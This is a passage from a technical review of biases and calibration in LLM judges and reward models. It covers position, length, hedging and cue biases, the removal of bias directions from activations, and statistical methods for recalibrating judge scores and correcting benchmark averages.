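Adding the two lines isolates θ, and subtracting them isolates β. Suppose a judge chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so 2θ is 0.49 and 2β is 0.90. Without the position effect, the judge would choose A 62% of the time. With only the first order, the 80% could be due to preference, position or any mixture of the two.

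This model gives each judge one β for all comparisons. Zarei and colleagues' results suggest that even the sign of β can change with the layout, so a developer would need to re-estimate β for each prompt template.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices can't show how often two answers are equally good. A judge that picks A in 60% of forced choices might detect a real difference every time or almost never. When Zarei and colleagues allowed ties by adding an "Equal" option, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. The judges often named a winner in one order and answered "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek chose "Equal" in one of its 1,200 article-first pairs, yet its disagreement in that layout rose from 53% to 70%, so mentioning the option changed its other answers.

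Letting the judges answer "Equal" worked better when they rated one criterion at a time and first wrote an analysis of both summaries. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without the "Equal" option or the analysis. Much of this consistency came from the judges answering "Equal" in both orders, which they did for 51 to 67% of comparisons. They named the same winner in both orders for only 9 to 29%.

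Zarei and colleagues think that position decides the verdict when a judge can't find a difference in quality. If so, the pairs whose verdicts flipped should be the most closely matched, but their wording was only slightly more similar than that of the other pairs (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because two summaries can be worded differently and still be equally good. The results for individual criteria fit the explanation better, since disagreement was highest for informativeness, which requires a judge to compare which facts each summary kept.

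Reward models score one response at a time, so the order of responses can't affect the score, but the order of options within a question can. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a DeBERTa-based reward model from 2023 and four newer ones, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. They put the correct option of multiple-choice questions in each position from A to D and measured each model's accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 15 to 28 percentage points for the older model, depending on the dataset, and 1 to 17 points for the newer ones. The older model favoured the last option, while the newer ones favoured the first option over the last.

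### How position enters the computation

The architecture may partly explain why answer order changes the score. Language models of this kind use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this rule alone favours early text, and that the effect grows with network depth.

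A three-token example shows why. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the three vectors again, but the first token's vector still contains only the first token, and the second token's vector is now half first token. The third token's vector therefore becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%.

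The general result is that token j's share of any later token's mix after t layers is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are positive constants below 1. For every token except the first, this bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added.

Position encodings, which tell the model how far apart two tokens are, usually have the opposite effect because they weaken attention to distant text. If attention in each of a model's t layers shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) for every token of distance, then with the two effects combined, text about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back has the most influence. With 32 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens. More layers move this peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has the same trade-off with a much gentler decay.

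A peak at a middle distance could explain why the judges' preference reversed with the layout. When the article comes first, both summaries are near the end of the prompt, and most judges favoured the one further back. When the article comes last, both summaries are a whole article away from the end, and all four judges favoured the nearer one. But nobody has measured such a peak in these judges, and the theory leaves a lot out. Its main theorem describes attention without MLPs or a residual stream, and Wu and colleagues tested it on small attention-only networks that looked up labels. Training data also affected which positions those networks favoured. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends of the text when the training answers were always at one end or the other.

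Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the components that carry position bias in actual judges. Switching off the few attention heads that ranked highest for this bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of questions.

About half of the bias remained, which suggests that other components also carry it. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect reaches the verdict indirectly, through later components, and more through MLPs than through attention. As in reward models, a component's direct contribution to the output is a poor guide to its influence. Across 41 judges, the ranking of components by direct contribution had a correlation of only 0.31 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. Direct contributions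 were largest around layer 30, while removal had the most effect around layer 18.

### Finding a length direction and removing it

Length is harder to test than order, because adding words usually adds content. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, although the winner was only 13 to 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the models revise their summaries to a fixed length, the longer summary's win rate fell to 57% and the average gap fell to about one word. The judges may have been rewarding length itself or the extra facts that a longer summary has room for.

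Fein and colleagues separated length from correctness by using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be much longer without being more correct. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one.

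To correct for length, they first estimated a direction for it. They recorded h, the activation that the reward head reads, for padded correct solutions (h⁺) and for the shorter correct ones (h⁻). The direction p is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖

They then subtracted the part of each activation that lies along p:

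h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. If the head is linear, r = w·h + b, the new reward is

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The correction subtracts the response's position along the length direction, p·h, multiplied by the head's weight on that direction, w·p. If p·h is 6 and w·p is 0.5, the response loses 3 points. If w·p is −0.5, because the model penalises length, the response gains 3 points. The formula therefore corrects a bias for or against length, and a developer could get the same result by editing the head's weights.

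The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after this correction.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
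| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that one was padded. It was favoring long text, and removing the length direction left its accuracy near chance. The newer models were biased against length, so padding the correct solution made them choose the wrong one more often, by 25 percentage points in the worst case. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to discourage long answers.

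Padding is a fault, and rewriting may have introduced some errors, so a lower reward for the padded solutions is partly reasonable. Ranking them below a wrong answer is harder to defend. In three of the four newer models, the correction recovered most of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy on short solutions by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the loss came from length rather than new errors. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it recovered only about two of the 7.5 percentage points lost.

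The newer models' penalty for deliberately padded text is large, but a simple correlation between length and reward would have missed it. On RewardBench 2, all four newer models gave higher rewards to longer responses overall, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations mix responses to different prompts, some of which need longer answers or have a higher prompt offset. Among 64 answers to the same mathematics problem, the average correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for the older one. When each model's highest-scoring answer was selected from the 64, removing the length direction raised the older model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The newer models' penalty therefore matters little among answers whose lengths vary naturally.

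Mukherjee and Sitaram applied the same idea to LLM judges, removing a small set of directions related to length (a length subspace) from the residual stream. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11. They don't define its unit, but the change of sign suggests a slight overcorrection. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change, so a judge may also need a better way of assessing quality.

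### Hedged answers

A response can also lose points for expressing doubt. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

All five models departed from this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points for the older model and by 23 to 31 points for the newer ones. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated plainly only 0.7% of the time.

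The researchers estimated a hedging direction from pairs with and without the opening phrase and removed it in the same way. The average penalty fell to less than 2 points in the newer models, and the remaining preference depended on whether the model had answered correctly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the plain wording almost every time. After the correction, it did so on 65% of the questions it answered correctly and 34% of those it got wrong. The activations evidently contained some information about the model's reliability that the hedging penalty had masked. The separation was weaker elsewhere, and on the mathematics questions the same model still preferred the plain wording on half of those it got wrong.

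Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a related test, the researchers added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to the correct answers and checked whether the level a model preferred tracked its accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing only half of the component (α = 0.5) did no harm. Removal can do more harm the more closely a model's preference for confident wording already tracks its accuracy.

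### Biases that one direction does not capture

The method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then preferred that wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction often reduced this but had drawbacks. On MMLU, the rate at which the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, but the rate at which it accepted right suggestions on questions it would otherwise have missed fell from 83% to 37%. On the mathematics questions, the same model became more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

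Agreement is good only when the user is right, but the direction captures agreement in either case. A classifier trained on the activations distinguished poorly between cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77. Telling them apart requires identifying the right answer, which was already the reward model's task.

Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to a model's style in the same group. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability that model assigned to a response than the other nine typically did, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Calling this a "style bias" assumes that such text isn't better, which the measure can't show, because Qwen2.5-7B might also assign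 higher probability to clearer answers. The evidence that this bias resists removal is also weaker, because it comes from classifiers that detected style only moderately well, and one direction accounted for most of what they could detect.

### Favourable and unfavourable cues

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested a wider range of cues on seven judges. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and, for each of seven cues, made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer. For the source cue, they put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before the answer. For the reviewer cue, they added a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Four of the cues left the answer itself unchanged, and three lightly edited it.

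The judges rated every version from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by 0.02 to 0.24 points, even after excluding two that lowered scores. The table gives the average change for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed source (GPT-4 or GPT-2) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
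| Wordiness | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Other reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations and authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Claimed revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Xu and colleagues compare this asymmetry to negativity bias in people. It persisted under a strict prompt that lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, so it wasn't caused by scores being too high to rise further.

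Part of the asymmetry may be a penalty for the added text. The note about reviewers lowered Llama's score even when 92% of them approved. We can split its effect into a drop of about 1.0 with either note and a shift of about 0.55 up or down depending on what the note says. A neutral note, such as one saying reviewers had read the answer, would test this. If it also lowered the score by about a point, most of the apparent negativity would be a penalty for irrelevant notes in an answer.

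A further objection to calling all of these effects biases is that some cues are real evidence of quality. GPT-2's answers are usually worse than GPT-4's, and an answer that most reviewers found unhelpful probably has something wrong with it. A judge that can't check an answer would be right to use these cues.

The results for reviewers' opinions don't fit this defence well. If Llama treated the reviews as evidence, 92% approval should have raised its score, and it should have relied on the reviews most where it was least able to check the answer itself. But the unfavourable note lowered the score by 2.46 points on common-sense questions and 2.13 on school science, and by only 1.38 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The defence is stronger for the claimed source, but a developer who uses a judge to find out which model is better can't let the model's name decide the result. Like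 the earlier scores that anchored judges' ratings, a cue may be informative and still defeat the purpose of an independent rating. The defence is strongest for length, because detailed answers often are better, so tests that hold correctness fixed are more convincing than correlations between length and score.

### What a cue does to the activations

Xu and colleagues then examined the activations of three of the judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar activations close together. At layer 25, the original answers formed a tight cluster, and most answers with a cue lay far from it.

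They interpret this displacement as bias, but it may only show that the model detected the added text. Favourable and unfavourable versions both moved away from the cluster, and position on the map was unrelated to the score. A classifier could also distinguish original answers from those with unfavourable cues almost perfectly (AUC of about 0.97), even when the scores did not change.

The direction they used for steering is more closely tied to scoring. For each cue, they kept only the pairs in which it had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. They subtracted the original answer's activation from that of the answer with the cue and summarised these differences as one direction, v. The two main types of method for estimating v gave related but different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.65 (1 would mean the same direction). Each cue's displacement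 covered roughly three to five dimensions, so v is only its main component.

They steered the judge in both directions for three unfavourable cues:

- Adding v to the activations of an original answer lowered its score, as the cue would have done.
- Subtracting v from the activations of an answer with the cue brought its score back close to the original.

They limited the strength so that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid ratings and the ranking of the answers stayed mostly the same. They used two controls to test whether the result depends on the direction. Random directions of the same size moved the scores less than a tenth as much. Directions taken from a different cue moved them 2 to 2.5 times less than the right direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than random ones.

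A random direction is a weak control. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything that later layers use, and any direction related to the score would do better. The swapped directions are more informative. Each cue seems to have its own component, as Xu and colleagues conclude, but the cues also share a substantial one. The shared component could be a direction for writing a lower digit, an ambiguity that also affected the steering experiments of Feldhus and colleagues. The choice of pairs makes this explanation likely, because in every pair the judge was about to give a lower rating to the version with the cue. For the reviewer cue, the researchers also steered at layer 31 of 32, where the model has almost finished choosing its output.

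Even if v represents the cue, the cue may normally lower the judge's score through a different mechanism. Using v to move the score both up and down doesn't rule this out, because pushing a rating up can cancel a drop that arose elsewhere. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that v is sufficient to move the score.

Removing a component from an ordinary run gives better evidence, because it tests whether the bias depends on something already present in that run. The head ablations and the removal of the length subspace by Mukherjee and Sitaram both do this. The evidence is even stronger for reward models with a linear head, because (p·h)(w·p) is exactly the amount the length direction contributes to a response's score, although that direction may include more than length. For judges, researchers could copy only the part along v from the original answer's run into the run with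 the cue, without rescaling it, and measure how much of the lost score returns.

### Predicting when a cue will lower the score

If the directions reflect how the judge uses a cue, they should help predict which answers will lose points. Xu and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict whether an unfavourable cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Its inputs were how far each activation lay along the cue directions in each layer. They trained it on six benchmarks and tested it on three others, which covered social reasoning, social stereotypes and graduate-level science.

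The predictor, which used only a few numbers tied to the cue directions, reached an AUC of 0.82 on the new benchmarks, compared with 0.85 on familiar ones. A more complex model that also used other information from the activations did better on familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. It had no training on the task and no information about the judge, while the predictor had learned from the judge's scores. Some of the gap therefore comes from training rather than from access to activations. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The judge's reported score would be another useful baseline, because activations recorded just before the rating contain the rating the judge is about to give, and low ratings are more common among answers that have lost points.

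The three test benchmarks used the same seven cues as the training data, often in nearly the same words. The result is good evidence that the directions carry over to new subject matter, but a developer would still need to know which cues to look for.

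## How well calibrated are numeric judgements?

A judge's ratings are calibrated if the responses it rates 4 would also average about 4 from human raters. Most tests check something weaker, such as whether the judge and the raters put responses in the same order. Four properties matter, and a judge can have some of them without the others:

- The ranking is correct if better responses get higher scores.
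- The level is correct if the judge's average score equals the average human rating.
- The spacing is correct if a one-point gap means the same difference as it does for the human raters.
- The uncertainty is honest if ratings that the judge gives with 80% probability match the human rating 80% of the time.

Suppose people rate five responses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. The pass mark is 6, so 40% pass. The table shows three judges, each with one fault.

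| | One point too high | Gaps halved | Neighbours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 4, 3, 5, 7, 6 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average error | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of error | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share that pass | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The judge that always scores one point too high has a perfect correlation with the human ratings, because correlation ignores any constant added to the scores. It also ignores their unit, so it misses the halved gaps. The average error reveals the judge that is too generous but misses the other two faults. Lin's concordance, which *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) uses instead of Pearson correlation, detects all three:

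concordance = 2 × covariance / (judge's variance + raters' variance + (difference between averages)²)

For the judge that scores one point too high, the concordance is 2×2 / (2 + 2 + 1²) = 0.8. The other judges also get 0.8, so the concordance alone can't show which fault a judge has. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports correlations, the average size of the error, and agreement on pass or fail. None of these statistics uses the judge's probabilities, so they can't show whether those probabilities are well calibrated.

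### Right order, wrong level

Judges that rank responses about equally well can give very different average scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings of AI responses by US workers, who rated tasks from occupations they had experience in. On the 1-to-9 scale, a 7 meant that a response was just good enough to use without edits. All 33 set-ups ordered pairs of responses better than chance. But the workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3 70B). Claude and one fine-tuned judge ordered pairs almost equally well (59.5% and 59.6%), but their average scores differed by 4.4 points.

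A nearly correct average doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but the model accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores clustered near the pass mark. The best way to choose a judge therefore depends on the quantity the developer will report. When Lyu and Thompson chose the judge with the best ordering on half of the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing by acceptance rate reduced this error to 5.8 points, and choosing by average score increased it to 17.3.

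Only one worker rated each response, so noise in those ratings may partly explain the weak ordering, which reached 65.8% at best. But random errors that average zero can't explain why Claude's scores were 3.2 points lower than the workers'.

How researchers count ties can also change how accurate a judge appears. Llama 3.3 70B gave the two items different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ranked. When it did, it ordered them correctly 63.1% of the time, but its accuracy on all pairs was 50.7%, counting a tie as half right. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends that researchers report how they treat ties and what share of the items the judge decided.

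A judge whose scores are too high or too low on average can still be useful for ranking. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a judge counted errors in summaries of mental health records. Its counts had a rank correlation of 0.77 with an annotator's but a concordance of 0.10, partly because it reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator did. *CliniCIRCA* concludes that such a judge can be used to choose which summaries to check first, but not to measure error rates.

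Low agreement doesn't always come from judges using the scale differently, however. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the rank correlations between three judges were almost the same as their agreement on absolute scores. Putting the judges on a common scale would therefore have done little to make them agree.

### Expected scores and written reasoning

The expected score usually ranks responses better than the most likely rating does. Wang and colleagues found that the gain is larger when the judge doesn't write an explanation before rating. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for judges that rated each response separately.

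| Judge | With reasoning: most likely → expected | Without reasoning: most likely → expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 87.4 | 84.0 → 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 72.7 | 72.2 → 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 63.8 | 62.7 → 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 64.6 | 66.0 → 75.2 |

The average gain is 7.4 percentage points without reasoning and 2.3 with reasoning, which narrows the distribution over ratings. Reasoning still helped the smaller judges choose directly between two responses, raising Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. These judges wrote only a brief explanation, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

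The expected score also gave better-calibrated preferences. Wang and colleagues converted each pair of distributions into a strength of preference from 0 to 1 and compared it with the average human vote. On MT-Bench, the mean squared error fell from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama.

But using the expected score does little to correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of news summaries with the average of three human ratings. For fluency, the mean squared error was 3.91 for GPT-4o mini's ratings and 3.41 for its expected scores. Predictions fitted to human ratings of other summaries reduced the error to 0.44 but hardly changed the rank correlation (from 0.32 to 0.33), so the fitting mostly corrected the judge's harshness.

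### Recalibrating with human ratings

The usual way to recalibrate a judge is to have people rate a sample of responses and fit a map from the judge's scores to the human ratings. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error. Suppose a judge gives 6, 7, 8 and 9 equally often, and people give those responses average ratings of 4.0, 5.5, 5.1 and 7.0. The averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so it pools them. The map sends 6 to 4.0, both 7 and 8 to 5.3, and 9 to 7.0. As *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes, this makes the average recalibrated score on the sample equal to the average human rating.

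A small sample of human ratings can be enough to improve a judge's calibration. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections to between 20 and 320 human ratings. Both its own method and a simple logistic regression gave more accurate ratings and better-calibrated probabilities than the uncorrected judges. But a flexible correction such as isotonic regression can overfit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that this happened when the judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values, and it recommends a smoother curve with a few parameters.

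A map of this kind can't separate tied responses, because equal scores stay equal, and it can't reverse a wrong ranking. It can create new ties, as it did between 7 and 8 in the example. It can also compress the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), isotonic regression on 300 expert-panel scores raised the ratings of judges that had been too strict, but the highest possible rating was still 5, so the range narrowed.

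A single map also can't correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose a judge gives a 7 both to medical answers that people rate 8 and to stories that people rate 6. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, the map leaves 7 unchanged. The average is right, but the medical answers are still scored a point too low and the stories a point too high. Adding a feature of the response to the map can help when the developer knows what causes the difference. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes response length, which improved its rankings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) fits a separate map for each task and leaves a joint map for different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

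Lyu and Thompson show that corrected scores can match workers' ratings on average but predict individual ratings and acceptance rates poorly. Isotonic regression reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points for all 32 set-ups with nearly complete data, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Acceptance rates were off by a median of 10.7 percentage points because the corrected score predicts an average, which is less extreme than individual ratings. If 100 responses all have a predicted rating of 6.6, none reaches the pass mark of 7, even though workers might accept 60 of them. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error in the acceptance rate to at most 0.1 percentage points. But a constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so a correct overall rate doesn't show that the judge can tell which responses are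 acceptable.

### Probes for a judge's uncertainty

A probe can estimate how likely a judge's verdict is to be right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last token's activations, after the judge had generated its reasoning, confidence and verdict on two responses. They trained and tested the probes on separate parts of PPE, a set of about 23,000 comparisons that covers both human preferences and objectively correct answers. Training minimises the Brier score, the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the probe's predicted probability that the verdict is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

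The table shows Llama 70B's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy after sorting verdicts into groups by confidence.

| Source of confidence | PPE, correctness | PPE, preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten verdicts | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

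The probe did best on new PPE comparisons and on JudgeBench, which it had not trained on. It used about a tenth of the computation needed to sample ten verdicts. However, it had learned from thousands of labelled verdicts, while the other two methods used none. A fairer test would use the same labels to recalibrate the judge's stated confidence.

The probe did worse on RewardBench, where judges are usually right. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's conservative estimates, which they consider useful where wrong verdicts have serious consequences. But the probe may simply have learned the judges' error rate on its training data, which would make it underconfident on easier benchmarks like RewardBench and overconfident on harder ones.

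### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

For ratings, a developer may want an interval that is likely to contain the human rating. Sheng and colleagues build such intervals with conformal prediction. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. Take n responses that people have rated, and predict each rating from the judge's output.
2. Record the size of each prediction error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
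3. For 90% coverage, let q be the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new response, extend the interval from the predicted rating minus q to the predicted rating plus q.

With 99 rated responses, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 0.8, a response with a predicted rating of 3.9 gets the interval from 3.1 to 4.7. On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the human rating, however poor the judge is, because larger errors produce wider intervals. The guarantee requires the rated and new responses to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which extends the approach to several judges, relies on the same condition.

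Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate versions with three judges. They used 1,600 news summaries, half of them for calibration. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, their preferred version produced intervals that averaged 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence. Both sets of intervals contained about 90% of the human ratings, but the scale only runs from 1 to 5, so the coherence intervals rule out little.

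On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, the same version covered only 84 to 86% of the ratings. The small samples, which the researchers suggest as the cause, should make coverage vary more between random splits without lowering its average, so some step in the method probably violates the conditions of the guarantee. Moving the ends of the intervals to ratings that people could give raised coverage to between 87 and 90%.

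Even a valid coverage guarantee applies only to the average across questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, intervals with 90% coverage overall could contain the human rating for all of the easy questions but only 80% of the hard ones.

### Correcting a benchmark average

Often a developer needs only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. A judge's errors don't cancel out in this average. Let θ be the true share, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The share that the judge accepts is then

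p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a chatbot that is right 50% of the time appears to be right 60% of the time. If it improves to 60%, it appears to reach 66%, so a gain of ten points looks like six. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate q₁ and q₀ from human labels and solve for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator, called J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small J magnifies any error in the estimates.

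A test of the correction used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena. It used human labels for 10% of the comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates, and was repeated on 100 random splits. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

For all seven judges they examined on this benchmark, averaging the human labels alone would have been more precise. Their analysis implies that even in the most favourable case, when θ is 50%, a judge with equal q₁ and q₀ needs both to be at least 0.85 to improve on the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

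Prediction-powered inference is a different approach that also works for ratings. It takes the judge's average rating on all responses and adds the average of human rating minus judge rating on a labelled sample. If the judge averages 4.1 overall and scores 0.6 points too high on the sample, the estimate is 3.5. A refinement called PPI++ relies less on the judge when its scores are uninformative. The gain can be small. In Lyu and Thompson's data, a judge that explains 8.5% of the variation can reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by at most 4.3%.

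Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled sample as on the new answers. Lee and colleagues assume only that q₁ and q₀ are the same on both, so their estimate stays correct even if the new answers are right more or less often than the labelled ones. But a judge may grade some chatbots more accurately than others. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

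| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula for θ, same error rates for both chatbots | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula for θ, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates to correct both chatbots' scores therefore made the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected, and even PPI++ overestimated the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each chatbot before sharing error rates between them. He also recommends making weaker claims when J is low or differs between chatbots.

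### Which human rating should a judge match?

When human raters disagree, the choice of target can change which judge looks better. Suppose five people rate a response 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Their mean is 4 and their median is 5. A judge that answers 4 has a smaller average squared error against the five ratings than a judge that answers 5 (2.4 against 3.4). But the judge that answers 5 has the smaller average absolute error (1.0 against 1.2).

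Testing against the mean also can't distinguish a judge that predicts the raters' disagreement from one that doesn't. If five people give ratings of 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the mean is 4. A judge that gives probabilities of 20% to a 1, 20% to a 4 and 60% to a 5 has an expected score of 4, and so does a judge that is certain of a 4, even though the second judge gives no probability to the ratings that four of the five people chose.

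When Wang and colleagues rounded GPT-4o's expected scores, a 99-point scale was better than a 9-point scale for picking winners but worse for predicting how people would vote. The finer scale broke many ties. Accuracy on MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous rose from 80.2% to 82.7%, but the mean squared error against the average human vote on all pairs also rose, from 0.146 to 0.182. Breaking ties can increase this error because a tie is the best prediction when votes split evenly, and on a unanimous pair, a wrong winner adds four times as much squared error as a tie.

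The mean is the natural target for a benchmark average. The median is less sensitive to a careless rater, but it can hide a serious fault that only one rater noticed. The full distribution keeps that rater's score and is the best target if the developer wants to know which responses to review again. Zhang and colleagues estimate a distribution over "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", while allowing for each rater's habits. On news summaries, the estimated uncertainty was higher where people disagreed more.

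Even a distribution of ratings can misrepresent what people think if each rater can give only one number. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that a rater may consider several ratings reasonable. If everyone accepts both 3 and 4, but people usually write 3 and the judge writes 4, the judge looks too generous even though nobody thinks its rating is wrong. Asking raters for every rating they would accept would distinguish this difference in habit from a disagreement about quality.

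## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

A judge's calibration holds for responses like the ones people rated. When a developer uses the score to improve a chatbot, the chatbot's responses change in whatever way raises the score. Small errors in the score can then have large effects.

### From a score to an update

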